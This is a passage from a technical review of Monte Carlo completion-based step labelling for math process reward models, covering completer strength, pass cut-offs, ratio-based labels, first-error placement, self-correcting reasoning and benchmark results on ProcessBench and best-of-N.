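Extra completions are easiest to justify on hard problems. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) run 128 completions per step if the completer's unaided success rate is below 0.1, 64 if it is between 0.1 and 0.9, and 32 if it is higher. For a sound step with a value of 0.05, going from 8 to 128 completions cuts the chance that all of them fail from 66% to 0.1%. But for a flawed step with a value of 0.01, the same increase raises the chance of at least one success from 8% to 72%. The extra completions are therefore worth running only if the rule for passing a step changes too, and Zhao and colleagues use a different rule.

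### Stronger completers

The audits have conflicting results on whether a stronger completer gives better labels. In the Athena audit, the two large completers gave better labels than the two small ones. In the audit by the Chinese Academy of Sciences team, accuracy did not rise steadily with completer size.

The mix of flawed and sound steps could explain much of this. Suppose that the strong and weak completers in the first table each label a sample of steps, with eight completions per step. If 12% of the steps are flawed, the strong completer labels 89% of all steps correctly and the weak one 83%. If half are flawed, the strong one's accuracy falls to 53%, while the weak one's is 84%. The weak completer becomes the more accurate one once about 17% of the steps are flawed.

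The samples in the two audits probably differed in this way, with about 12% of the steps flawed in Athena's and, by the earlier estimate, 45% to 59% in the other. Model size is also an imperfect guide to mathematical ability, since that audit mixed general models with smaller ones specialised in mathematics.

At the extreme, a completer that recovers from every error has $f = 1$. The false-positive rate is then 100% even with a single completion, and every flawed step gets a soft label of 1, so no cut-off can separate flawed steps from sound ones.

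Wang and colleagues, who developed Athena, came close to this extreme when they tried DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as their strong completer. It is a "thinking" model, trained to reason at length and check its own work, and more than 98% of the steps passed. If 12% of the steps were flawed, as in PRM800K, at most a sixth of those were labelled as flawed. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so being trained to check its work seems to matter more here than size.

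Ding and colleagues conclude that a completer's ability must match the problem's difficulty, because strong models repair mistakes on easy problems and weak ones fail throughout on hard problems. They measure the match by the unaided success rate.

Their results on ProcessBench fit this account. Labels from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that placed the first error too late came mostly from problems the model usually solved, while such labels from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were spread more evenly across problems. Overall, though, each model's labels were more accurate on the problems it usually solved, apparently because the drop in false negatives outweighed the rise in repairs.

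The unaided success rate only partly measures the match. It is low when a completer can't finish sound work, but it doesn't show how often the completer repairs flawed work. Two models could both solve a problem 90% of the time, but one might recover from a given mistake in 80% of its completions and the other in 5%. Running each model from a few hundred steps that people have marked as flawed would measure $f$ directly.

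Ding and colleagues have some protection against overly strong completers because the same model writes the solutions and completes them. If the model always solves a problem, it produces no wrong solutions to label. Any wrong solution it does produce means it has failed to repair its own mistake at least once.

The completer's strength isn't decisive either when the aim is to measure a step's value instead of its validity. Setlur and colleagues prove that a completer of any strength can help improve another model by reinforcement learning, as long as the completer can distinguish between steps that the other model can't.

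### Higher cut-offs

The obvious remedy is to require more successes if one lucky success is enough for a flawed step to pass. Zhang and colleagues tested this with eight completions per step and 3 million training examples. They trained a separate PRM for each cut-off, where a cut-off of 0 is the usual rule that one success is enough.

| Cut-off | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
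| 0 | 40.2 | 65.5% |
| 1/8 | 40.2 | 65.3% |
| 2/8 | 39.0 | 65.0% |
| 3/8 | 37.9 | 64.8% |
| 4/8 | 36.6 | 64.9% |
| 5/8 | 35.6 | 64.5% |
| 6/8 | 33.6 | 64.6% |
| 7/8 | 29.5 | 64.4% |

The models got steadily worse at finding errors as the cut-off rose above 1/8, while best-of-8 accuracy fell by only about a point. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the usual rule.

This result is surprising if false positives are the main worry. The two invented completers suggest an explanation. Suppose a step needs at least six successes in eight completions to pass. With the strong completer, only 0.6% of sound steps fail and only 1% of flawed steps pass, so the labels are almost perfect. With the weak one, more than 99% of sound steps fail. A large training set contains both easy and hard problems for the completer, and a strict cut-off ruins the labels for the hard ones.

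The same count can be evidence for opposite conclusions, depending on the completer. With the strong completer, exactly one success in eight is practically impossible after a sound step but happens 20% of the time after a flawed one, so it suggests that the step is flawed. With the weak completer, it happens 34% of the time after a sound step and 14% of the time after a flawed one, so it suggests that the step is sound if the two kinds of step are equally common.

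The experiments in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* agree with those of Zhang and colleagues about the cut-off, even though the paper argues that steps with very few successes behave like wrongly labelled ones and make training noisier. The training set had 16 completions per step, and F1 was measured on VisualProcessBench, a set of human-labelled solutions to problems with images. Raising the cut-off from 0 to 1/16 and then 2/16 lowered the F1 from 65.1 to 64.3 and 63.0 for one underlying model, and from 65.6 to 65.3 and 62.7 for another.

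Choosing which solutions to train on did help. The results below are for the first of those models. Each subset contains a quarter of the solutions, and all labels follow the usual rule.

| Solutions in the subset | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.4 |
| Lowest average share of successes | 64.2 |
| Those with both "correct" and "wrong" steps first, then random ones to fill the quota | 64.7 |
| Highest share of successes among the steps that pass | 62.8 |
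| Best combination of mixed labels and high success | 65.5 |

The difference between relabelling and discarding could explain part of the apparent conflict. A higher cut-off labels a sound but difficult step as negative, which trains the PRM on a false label. Leaving the solution out is less harmful because it only removes training data. The paper gives much the same reason for the failure of higher cut-offs, which is that steps with few successes include both hard but sound steps and flawed steps that succeed by luck.

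But the evidence that these steps do harm is fairly weak. The solutions with the lowest success rates were better training data than random ones, probably because 12.6% of their steps were labelled "wrong", compared with 3.6% in the random subset. The mixed subset is a fairer comparison for them, since 11.0% of its steps were labelled "wrong" and its average share of successes was higher (0.72 instead of 0.60), but it did only half a point better. The subset with the most reliable "correct" labels did worse than the random one.

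The winning method also ranks whole solutions, so it doesn't remove individual steps with few successes. The largest share of the solutions it selects have passing steps that succeed only 20% to 60% of the time. A direct test would be to train three PRMs on the same solutions, with the doubtful steps labelled "correct" for one, labelled "wrong" for another and excluded for the third.

### Labels relative to the unaided success rate

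If the right cut-off depends on the difficulty of the problem, one can compare the success rate after a step with the rate from the bare problem. Sun and colleagues call this ratio the contribution of the step. Writing $c_0$ for the problem alone and $c_t$ for the prefix that ends with step $t$, it is

$$C_t = \frac{V(c_t)}{V(c_0)}$$

A step passes if its contribution is above 0.5. The team chose this cut-off after looking at the 1,000 PRM800K steps, where sound steps became more common and flawed ones rarer as the contribution increased. They say any cut-off between 0 and 1 would have separated these steps better than the usual rule.

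Suppose a completer solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On each problem, a routine sound step doesn't change the chance of success, and a flawed step lowers it.

| Problem | Step | Value | Passes the usual rule (N = 8) | Fixed cut-off of 0.5 | Contribution | Relative cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | sound | 0.90 | almost always | correct | 1.00 | correct |
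| | flawed | 0.30 | 94% | wrong | 0.33 | wrong |
| Hard | sound | 0.10 | 57% | wrong | 1.00 | correct |
| | flawed | 0.01 | 8% | wrong | 0.10 | wrong |

With exact values, only the relative cut-off labels all four steps correctly. The usual rule accepts the flawed step on the easy problem, and the fixed cut-off rejects the sound step on the hard one.

But with only eight completions, the ratio would be nearly useless on the hard problem, because a completer with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing all eight times. Sun and colleagues therefore keep sampling from the bare problem until each completer has at least ten right answers, which takes about 100 attempts at this rate. Even with another 100 completions from the step, the ratio for the sound step would fall below 0.5 by chance roughly 7% of the time.

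Ding and colleagues use the same ratio as a soft label, capped at 1:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{V(c_t)}{V(c_0)},\ 1\right)$$

The label is the success rate after a step divided by the model's unaided success rate, which is meant to make it the same whichever model writes the completions. If a strong model solves a problem 90% of the time unaided and 72% of the time after a certain step, the label is 0.8. A weak model with rates of 30% and 24% gives the same label. The formula applies only near the first step that fails completely, and earlier steps get ordinary hard labels. The unaided rate is estimated from 64 or 128 attempts per problem, and 128 gave noticeably better PRMs from the same amount of training data.

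The correction assumes that a completer's weakness reduces its chances by the same factor everywhere in a problem. That is reasonable for routine steps, but there are several cases where it fails:

- **A hard step done correctly.** Suppose that a key insight raises the value on the hard problem from 0.1 to 0.8, and a later mistake lowers it to 0.2. The contribution of the mistaken step is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so it passes easily.
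- **A valid step towards a dead end.** Long division of $7^{100}$ by 13 might lower a small model's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. The contribution is 0.2, so the step fails even though it is true.
- **An error that the completer nearly always repairs.** If the value on the easy problem falls only from 0.90 to 0.85, the contribution is 0.94 and the flawed step passes.

Zhao and colleagues avoid the first of these problems by dividing by the value just before the step instead of the value at the start. The mistake after the insight then scores 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, well below their cut-off of 0.8. They also tried requiring every step to increase the chance of success, but this worked poorly. A routine sound step leaves the value about the same, so sampling noise alone would put its estimated ratio below 1 about half the time.

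Zhao and colleagues' ratio doesn't help with the other two problems. They want a positive step to be "both correct and beneficial", so they may regard a low label for the dead end as right. Besides using the ratio, they have a large language model, QwQ-32B, judge each step separately with the help of computer code, and they discard any solution in which the two methods disagree about a step. This removes about 51% of their data.

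The training results for relative labels are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from using a ratio. Sun and colleagues used a PRM trained on 50,000 of their labelled steps to choose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. With solutions from Gemma2-2B, the chosen answer was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 34.6% for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data. The two datasets also differ in their solutions, completers and balance between "correct" and "wrong" labels. Best-of-N selection like this is also a weak test of whether a PRM recognises valid steps.

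### Agreement between a weak and a strong completer

Wang and colleagues run a weak completer and a strong one, rather than searching for a single well-matched completer, and keep only the steps on which their hard labels agree. The weak completer typically errs by failing after a sound step, and the strong one by succeeding after a flawed step. A "correct" label is therefore more credible when even the weak completer succeeded, and a "wrong" label when even the strong one failed. The Athena audit found that two completers of similar strength lack this advantage.

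For the strong and weak completers in the first table, with eight completions each and unrelated mistakes, the filter would do the following:

| | Both pass | Both fail | They disagree, so the step is dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound steps** | 83% | almost none | 17% |
| **Flawed steps** | 14% | 5% | 81% |

If 12% of all steps are flawed, 98% of the labels left after filtering are right. But filtering removes most of the flawed steps, and about three quarters of those that remain are labelled "correct". High accuracy after filtering therefore doesn't guarantee that a PRM will be trained on many properly labelled errors.

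The real filter doesn't seem to have been this lopsided. In the 5,000 solutions Wang and colleagues kept for training, 21% of the steps were labelled "wrong", compared with 19% in a much larger set they labelled in the ordinary way. Their strong completer evidently still failed often enough to produce negative examples, though some of these may be sound steps from which neither model reached the right answer.

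The filter mainly drops sound steps that are hard to continue from and flawed steps that a good mathematician could repair. These are difficult cases for a PRM to learn, so dropping them harms its training in a way that the accuracy of the remaining labels doesn't reflect.

Agreement also can't remove errors unrelated to the completers' strength. Both completers will usually pass a false remark that nothing later depends on, and both may guess the answer to a question with few options. Both will also fail after a sound step if the answer key is wrong, if the checker can't read the usual form of the answer, or if the rest of the problem is too hard even for the stronger model. Adding more completers doesn't change these cases, which may be why Wang and colleagues saw no significant improvement from it.

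## Where in a solution do the labels place the first error?

Training a PRM usually requires only one fact about each solution, the position of its first error. Gadetsky and colleagues write out the standard objective. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the PRM assigns to step $t$ being correct. If the labels place the first error at step $j$, training maximises

$$\log(1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t$$

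This trains the PRM to approve every step before $j$ and reject step $j$. Steps after $j$ don't appear in the formula.

One wrong label can therefore make a whole solution misleading as training data. Suppose the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 6. If all eight completions from the sound step 3 happen to fail, the PRM learns to reject step 3 and is not trained on the sound steps 4 and 5 or the real error. If the labels instead place the error at step 8, the PRM learns to approve the flawed step 6 and whatever step 7 builds on it.

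Sun and colleagues describe a different convention, which keeps the steps after the first error and labels them all wrong. Placing the first error too early then mislabels more sound steps. In the same example, three sound steps would be labeled wrong instead of one.

### How wrong labels add up over a solution

The Math-Shepherd team's best labels matched human ones on 86% of steps. If each label in a five-step solution is right with probability 0.86, independently of the others, all five are right with probability

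$$0.86^5 \approx 0.47$$

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, Ding and colleagues' labels matched the human experts on 48.2% of ProcessBench solutions. A flawed solution matches if the labels are right up to the first error, while a fully correct solution matches only if all of them are right. The correct solutions in ProcessBench average about seven steps, and Zheng and colleagues report that many of the errors in the flawed ones come within the first six, so five labels per solution is a reasonable guess. A match rate of 48.2% would then require an accuracy of about 86% per step, which means that labels wrong on 14% of steps would fail to match the experts on more than half of the solutions. This helps to explain why Ding and colleagues' error rates, which count solutions, look so much worse than the others.

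Treating wrong labels as independent is only an approximation. The share of five-step solutions with no wrong labels would be 86% if wrong labels occurred only in solutions whose labels were all wrong, and 30% if no solution had more than one. The real share is probably between the figure for independence and 86%, because a hard problem or an unreadable answer puts all of a solution's sound steps at risk of being mislabelled together. Neighbouring prefixes also share most of their text, so a completer that can repair an error after one step can often repair it after the next.

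The labels also misjudge sound and flawed steps at different rates, which affects whether they place the first error too early or too late. Suppose they mark 5% of sound steps as flawed and 30% of flawed steps as sound, again independently.

| True first error | Labels place it too early | Exactly right | Too late or missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 10% | 63% | 27% |
| Step 6 | 23% | 54% | 23% |
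| Step 10 | 37% | 44% | 19% |

Labels from the same completer place the first error too late when it comes early in a solution and too early when it comes late. A late error follows many sound steps, and labeling any of them as wrong places the first error too early.

### Late placement on problems the completer can solve

Early placements are concentrated on problems that the completer rarely solves. Ding and colleagues also examined problems that the completer solved in at least 75% of its unaided attempts, focusing on solutions in which the labels had found an error but put it on the wrong step. Most of these labels were near the true error, and more came after it than before it.

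This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison of gaps leaves out the worst cases, in which the labels missed the error altogether. Ding and colleagues put flawed solutions that pass completely in a separate category. The labels also tend to place errors late partly because of the choice of problems, since a completer that usually succeeds seldom fails from a sound step.

Their explanation is that the completer repairs the first error but can't repair them all once more errors accumulate. A simple calculation shows how this would produce small gaps. Suppose the completer has a 10% chance of repairing any one error, it must repair all of them to succeed, and every step after the first error adds a new one. With eight completions per step, the labels would place the first error at the correct step 43% of the time, one step late 53% of the time, and more than one step late only 4% of the time.

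A single error could have a similar effect if later steps build on it. A completer can correct "There are 20 multiples of 5 below 100" by writing 19 in the next line, but after "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" it has to notice the error and undo two lines. The label positions don't show which of these happened.

Because the gaps are small, Ding and colleagues use their rescaled soft labels only near the labelled error. If the labelled error is at step 6, the true first error may well be at step 4 or 5, so these two steps get soft labels instead of a plain "correct". A tolerance of two steps worked well in their experiments, while applying soft labels to the whole solution added too much noise.

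### How one recovery misleads a binary search

Luo and colleagues state that their binary search assumes no false positives or negatives, so rollouts must never succeed again after the first error. The invented eight-step solution below violates this condition.

| Step | Status | Successful completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 7 of 8 |
| 2 | sound | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | first error | 0 of 8 |
| 4 | builds on the error | 1 of 8 |
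| 5 to 8 | build on the error | 0 of 8 each |

The search starts at step 4. One completion succeeds, so the search places the error in the second half. It tests step 6 and then step 5, both of which fail, and reports step 5 as the first error. It never tests step 3. A method that goes through the steps in order would have stopped at step 3, which is the right answer.

Luck alone can produce this pattern. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering, there is about a one in four chance that all eight fail after step 3 and at least one succeeds after step 4. A later step can also make recovery easier by exposing the problem. In the earlier example of two squares that differ by 133, the strong completer backtracked because $x$ and $y$ came out as fractions. A prefix that already contains the fractions gives it a stronger hint than one that stops at the wrong factorisation.

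A binary search finds *a* step where success turns into failure. If there is only one such step, it is the first error according to the labels. The table has two, steps 3 and 5, and the choice of midpoint determines which one the search finds.

When the error comes early, recoveries are therefore more likely to mislead the search than step-by-step labelling. Suppose that every sound prefix passes and that each flawed one passes with probability 0.3. If the error is at step 3, step-by-step labelling finds it 70% of the time. The search finds it only 49% of the time, because the prefixes ending at steps 4 and 3 must both fail. If the error is at step 1, the prefixes ending at steps 4, 2 and 1 must all fail, and the search's accuracy drops to 34%. The difference would be smaller if recovery became less likely as errors accumulated.

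Binary search also leaves larger gaps between the actual first error and the labelled one. If a completion from step 4 recovers from an error in step 1, the search places the error at step 5 or later, whereas step-by-step labelling can catch it at any step along the way. Ding and colleagues labelled the first step without a successful completion as the error, so their finding that large gaps are rare may not hold for binary search.

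Luo and colleagues also reuse completions, which can carry a labeling mistake into later searches. When a prefix passes with some failed completions, those failures become candidates for later searches. If the prefix contains an undetected error, all of these searches treat it as sound. They reduce the risk by leaving out problems that are too easy or too hard for the model, and by preferring prefixes with high success rates. They also use soft labels for their main results, so one success in eight counts as 0.125 rather than as fully correct.

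### Do errors come earlier in harder problems?

Sun and colleagues suspected that language models, like people, go wrong early in hard problems and make calculation slips late in easy ones. They located the first error in 22,000 wrong solutions and plotted its relative position against the problem's difficulty. The first error came earlier in harder problems, a correlation they call strong.

They don't explain how they found the positions. Labelling 22,000 solutions by hand would have been a large project, and the only labelling method they describe is based on completions. They also measured difficulty by how often the completers solved the problem unaided. If they used completions to find the positions too, weak completers could have produced the pattern regardless of what the solutions contained.

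Suppose the first error is always at step 6, however hard the problem is. On an easy problem, the five sound steps nearly always pass, so the labels place the error at step 6 or later. On a hard problem, where the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from each sound prefix, the usual rule places the error within the first two steps 89% of the time. A plot of these labels would show the first error occurring much earlier on harder problems, even though its true position is the same. Sun and colleagues' own rule, which compares each step with the unaided success rate, would weaken this effect but not remove it.

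The human labels in ProcessBench offer a rough check. Zheng and colleagues report the range of steps that contains a large share of the errors.

| Problems | Average length of flawed solutions | Many errors fall in | Middle of that range, relative to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 steps | steps 1–4 | 47% |
| MATH | 6.8 | steps 1–4 | 37% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | steps 2–6 | 45% |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | steps 2–6 | 47% |

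There is no sign here that errors come earlier in harder problems, but the comparison is crude because the ranges aren't averages and the four datasets differ in more than difficulty. ProcessBench also includes flawed solutions with right answers, which Sun and colleagues left out. A better test would sort the ProcessBench solutions by a completer's unaided success rate and compare where human annotators placed the first error. Until someone does this, the trend could be real, an artefact or some of both.

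Sun and colleagues use the trend to choose where a binary search starts. They move the first test towards the beginning by a quarter of the solution's length on hard problems, and towards the end by the same amount on easy ones. Over 800 wrong solutions, this reduced the number of tested steps by only about 3%, from 2,620 to 2,539. Even this reduction isn't evidence that the trend is real, because a search is faster whenever it starts near the position that the *labels* will give, whether or not that position is correct.

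### What happens after the first error?

Suppose a solution wrongly states that there are 20 multiples of 5 below 100. Its next step, "Six numbers are on both lists", is true and does not depend on the mistake. The arithmetic in the step after that, "So 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 numbers qualify", is correct, but the conclusion is false.

If the label describes the step on its own, a valid step after a mistake is correct. A false conclusion that follows from a false premise is harder to judge. Havrilla and colleagues' definition of a PRM allows the first kind of step to score 1, but they don't say how to score the second.

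The prefix labels that Jia and colleagues use avoid the difficulty because they mark both later steps wrong. A solution's labels can then change only once, from "correct" to "wrong", so finding that change is the same as finding the first error. Such labels are often good enough for a search that has to decide whether to abandon a partial solution. They are less suitable for teaching a model which steps to write, because a true and useful step is labeled "wrong" if it follows a mistake.

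Labels from completions match neither definition, so discarding everything after the first error is a sensible precaution when solutions are short and rarely contain self-corrections.

### Reasoning that withdraws its own mistakes

Newer "thinking" models often write long solutions in which they try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Suppose a model writes a 50-step solution, makes a mistake in step 4 and corrects it in step 6. Stopping at the first error discards the last 46 steps, including the correction.

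Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose two rules in *Beyond the First Error* for labeling the steps after a mistake. A step is wrong if it builds on the mistake (*error propagation*), and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach (*error cessation*). The labels can therefore switch between wrong and correct each time the reasoning does.

Jia and colleagues also suggest extending their prefix labels by treating the reasoning as a graph that links each conclusion to the claims it depends on. When the model retracts a claim, that claim and everything that depends on it leave the graph, and the label applies only to what remains. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiment on self-correcting solutions.

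The next table applies these definitions to an invented solution. The judgements are an interpretation of each rule.

| Step | Step on its own | Prefix | Yang and colleagues | Jia and colleagues, without retracted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100. | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. There are 20 multiples of 5. | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 3. Six numbers are on both lists. | correct | wrong | unclear | wrong |
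| 4. So 33 + 20 − 6 = 47 qualify. | unclear | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 5. Wait, 100 is not below 100, so there are only 19. | correct | wrong | correct | correct |
| 6. So 33 + 19 − 6 = 46 qualify. | correct | wrong | correct | correct |

Neither of Yang and colleagues' two rules covers step 3, because the step doesn't build on the mistake or correct it. The graph's weakness is different: someone has to work out what the model has retracted, which is easy when the model writes "Wait" but not when it replaces 20 with 19 without saying so.

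Labels from completions would approve all six steps if the solution itself counted as one of the successes, since it reaches 46. This is one reason Yang and colleagues give for not using completions to label long reasoning. When a model keeps correcting itself, its final answer shows little about the intermediate steps. They also found that the labels depended heavily on the completer. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model to write long solutions in clear steps, then had both label the same 1,000 solutions. The two models agreed on only 79% of steps, and on a smaller share in longer solutions. One label is wrong wherever they differ, so the two models' error rates averaged at least 10.5%.

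Computing time is another obstacle. Running eight completions for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Yang and colleagues therefore gave their two rules to a reasoning model and had it judge the steps directly. In a comparison on the same solutions, a PRM trained on the judge's labels picked a right answer from 64 candidates 78.6% of the time, against 76.0% for one trained on labels from completions. The gain is modest, and the comparison measured final answers, not whether the PRM follows the reasoning.

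Yang and colleagues also tested three existing PRMs on solutions with right answers. Some were free of errors, and others contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones, while a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 79% and 27%. They take the drop as evidence that current PRMs handle self-correction badly, but part of it reflects a different definition of a correct solution. A PRM that is supposed to report the first error should reject a solution that contains one, even if the model fixes it later.

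A model can also withdraw a step that contains no mistake. The judge model in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* looks for explicit corrections, but its instructions also count a "misleading direction" as a flaw. If a model sensibly tries long division on $7^{100}$ and then gives up, the judge could mark its valid first step as incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues' rule for abandoned approaches would count the same step as correct.

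How much this matters depends on how often models really correct themselves. *First Try Matters* (2025) divides long solutions at the first candidate answer and treats what follows as reflection. Training on solutions with a lot of reflection improved accuracy, but mainly because the models' first answers were right more often, not because they learned to fix wrong ones. This suggests that many steps after the first answer are less important than they look. The result doesn't settle how to label mistakes that a model makes and withdraws before its first answer.

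## What does a reward model learn from mislabelled steps?

Mislabelled steps follow patterns that a process reward model (PRM) can learn. Completers tend to repair errors that are easy to fix, which makes flawed steps look sound. They also tend to fail after sound steps on problems they find hard, which makes those steps look flawed. A PRM trained on these labels can learn to misjudge steps in the same ways. Random labelling mistakes do limited harm to a model that sees enough examples, because they don't push it in any particular direction.

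Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by training four PRMs from the same language model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on labels from different sources. They trained one on Math-Shepherd's public data and another on PRM800K's human labels. They trained the other two on their own 860,000 solutions, one with labels from completions and the other with labels from a judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checked each solution step by step for errors.

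| Source of labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy | Errors found in flawed solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| Completions (the team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Judge model (the team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% | 26.2% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% | 38.2% |

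The reward model trained on PRM800K, which has human labels, was the best at finding errors, even though PRM800K has less than a third as many solutions as the team's own data. Its advantage extended to problems harder than the MATH problems that PRM800K covers. However, the two datasets also contain different solutions, so the human labels may not explain all of the advantage.

The comparison between completion-based labels and the judge's labels is cleaner, because only the labels differ. The advantage of the judge's labels came entirely from the harder problems. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on completion-based labels had the higher F1, 74.0 against 60.9, and found more of the errors. On Omni-MATH, its F1 was 19.8 against 36.1.

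More labels of the same kind didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues trained on 3 million examples labelled by completions, the F1 was 40.2, about the same as with 860,000. They argue that more data can still improve such PRMs, but their evidence is that PRMs trained on their data outperform those trained on Math-Shepherd's, which differs in its problems, solutions and completer besides its size.

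### Why best-of-8 gives the opposite order

On the team's own data and PRM800K, ranking the label sources by best-of-8 accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by F1. This is partly because best-of-8 grades only the final answer of the chosen solution. Suppose all eight candidates have flawed reasoning, but one happens to reach the right answer. A more lenient PRM may pick that candidate and get full credit, while a stricter one gives all eight a low score and may pick a wrong answer.

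A perfect judge of steps would select a correct answer whenever at least one candidate solution is sound, since a sound solution also has the right answer. Rejecting flawed steps can lower accuracy only when every candidate with the right answer used flawed reasoning, which is more likely on hard problems.

Math-Shepherd seems to include an example by accident. A Hungarian exam question asks for the 13th term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. From 256 candidates, the paper's PRM picked a solution with the right answer, −18. The second step of that solution gives the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$, where $d$ is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is $108 + 15d$, but the PRM gave the step 0.85 out of 1. The mistake need not affect the answer, because the equal sums mean that the seventh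 term, $18 + 6d$, is zero, which is enough to find $d$. Unless the 30 is a misprint, the paper presents a flawed solution as the correct one, and best-of-N would count it as a success.

Zhang and colleagues measured this tolerance on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. The last column of the table shows how often each PRM found the error, averaged over the four problem sets. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found 19 of the 521. Labelling by completions is especially likely to mark these flawed steps correct, because the solution itself shows that a model can still reach the right answer from there. Even the PRM trained on human labels missed most of the errors.

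The reversal in best-of-8 is less solid than the difference in tolerance. The gap between completions and human labels is only one percentage point, and about two thirds of it comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math. The order also depends on how the step scores are combined into a score for the solution:

| Source of labels | Product of all scores | Lowest score | Last score only |
|---|---|---|---|
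| Completions (860,000) | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.7% |
| Judge model (860,000) | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 65.6% | 64.7% |

The PRM trained on completions comes last when answers are ranked by their lowest step score, as expected from its F1, but it leads by more than a point when they are ranked by their final step score. That is the only result in the table that beats a majority vote among the eight answers, which is right 66.2% of the time.

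Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a PRM trained on completions predicts success, so its last score predicts whether the finished answer is right, which is what best-of-8 tests. This PRM therefore works like an outcome reward model when it is used in the way that suits it best.

### Both kinds of error in one model's scores

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports all the step scores for the two examples described earlier, the base-3 conversion and the claim that 481 is prime. The first solution correctly subtracts 212 from 2121 in base 3. The second gives the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101 as 484 instead of 40. The scores below, out of 100, come from the PRM trained on uncorrected completion labels.

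| Sound solution | Score | Flawed solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 92.6 | Introduction | 93.8 |
| 2121 in base 3 is 70. | 90.8 | 10,101 = 3 × 3367 | 91.4 |
| 212 in base 3 is 23. | **40.3** | 3367 = 7 × 481 | 90.1 |
| 70 − 23 = 47 | 67.4 | The prime factors are 3, 7 and 481. | **88.9** |
| 47 is 1202 in base 3. | 69.7 | The smallest is 3 and the largest is 481. | 86.7 |
| Final answer: 1202 | 91.3 | 3 + 481 = 484 | 61.5 |
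| | | Final answer: 484 | 58.9 |

With a cut-off of 50, this PRM would report an error in the sound solution and none in the flawed one. The low score for a correct conversion is what one would expect after training on false negatives. (As printed, the conversion writes its last term as 1 before using the correct 2, but the PRMs trained on cleaner labels still gave the step a high score.)

In the flawed solution, the score hardly changes at the false claim and drops two steps later, when the wrong sum appears. Labels based on completions often mark errors late in the same way.

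These scores also show why the last score suits this kind of PRM. The flawed solution has the higher minimum (58.9 against 40.3), the higher average (81.6 against 75.4) and the higher product (0.22 against 0.15, with scores as fractions). Only the last score puts the sound solution ahead, by 91.3 to 58.9. The two solutions answer different questions, so a PRM would never rank them against each other in practice. The team chose both cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such scores are.

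To check whether PRMs rely on final answers, Zhang and colleagues counted how often each of eleven PRMs gave its lowest score in a solution to the last step. For four of them the share was above 40%, which the team interprets as a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome.

That may be right, but a PRM can also produce this pattern while judging the steps well. A PRM trained on repeatedly corrected labels scored the false claim about 481 at 35.8 and the last two steps at 28.7 and 26.9. Its lowest score was therefore on the final answer, even though it had caught the error when it appeared. The labels also can't be the whole cause. The Math-Shepherd team's own PRM put its lowest score on the last step in 44.5% of solutions, while the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data did so in only 9.8%.

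### The same method with opposite faults

Two PRMs trained on labels made by the same basic method can fail very differently. On Omni-MATH, the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data finds 4.0% of the errors and accepts 95.0% of the correct solutions. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, from the open-source project RLHFlow, finds 9.6% of the errors but accepts only 45.2% of the correct solutions.

Neither is much use on these problems. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average, so a program that picked 55% of solutions at random, marked a random step in each as the error, and accepted the rest as correct would find about 6% of the errors and accept 45% of the correct solutions.

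Different completers could explain the contrast. One that often recovers from errors but rarely fails after sound steps produces labels that teach leniency. One that often fails after sound steps teaches a PRM to reject them. Math-Shepherd's completer had trained on the problems it was labelling, which should have made such failures rarer. But the two PRMs also differ in their underlying models and training objectives, so some other results on Omni-MATH are needed to narrow down the cause:

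| PRM | Finds the first error | Clears correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, Math-Shepherd's data | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Math-Shepherd team's own PRM | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen model, 860,000 solutions labelled by completions | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 9.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen model, 860,000 solutions labelled by a judge | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen model, PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.3% |

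The underlying model clearly matters, since Math-Shepherd's own PRM is much less lenient than the Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd's data. The data matter too. When the same Qwen model is trained instead on the 860,000 solutions labelled by completions, the share of correct solutions it clears falls from 95.0% to 54.4%.

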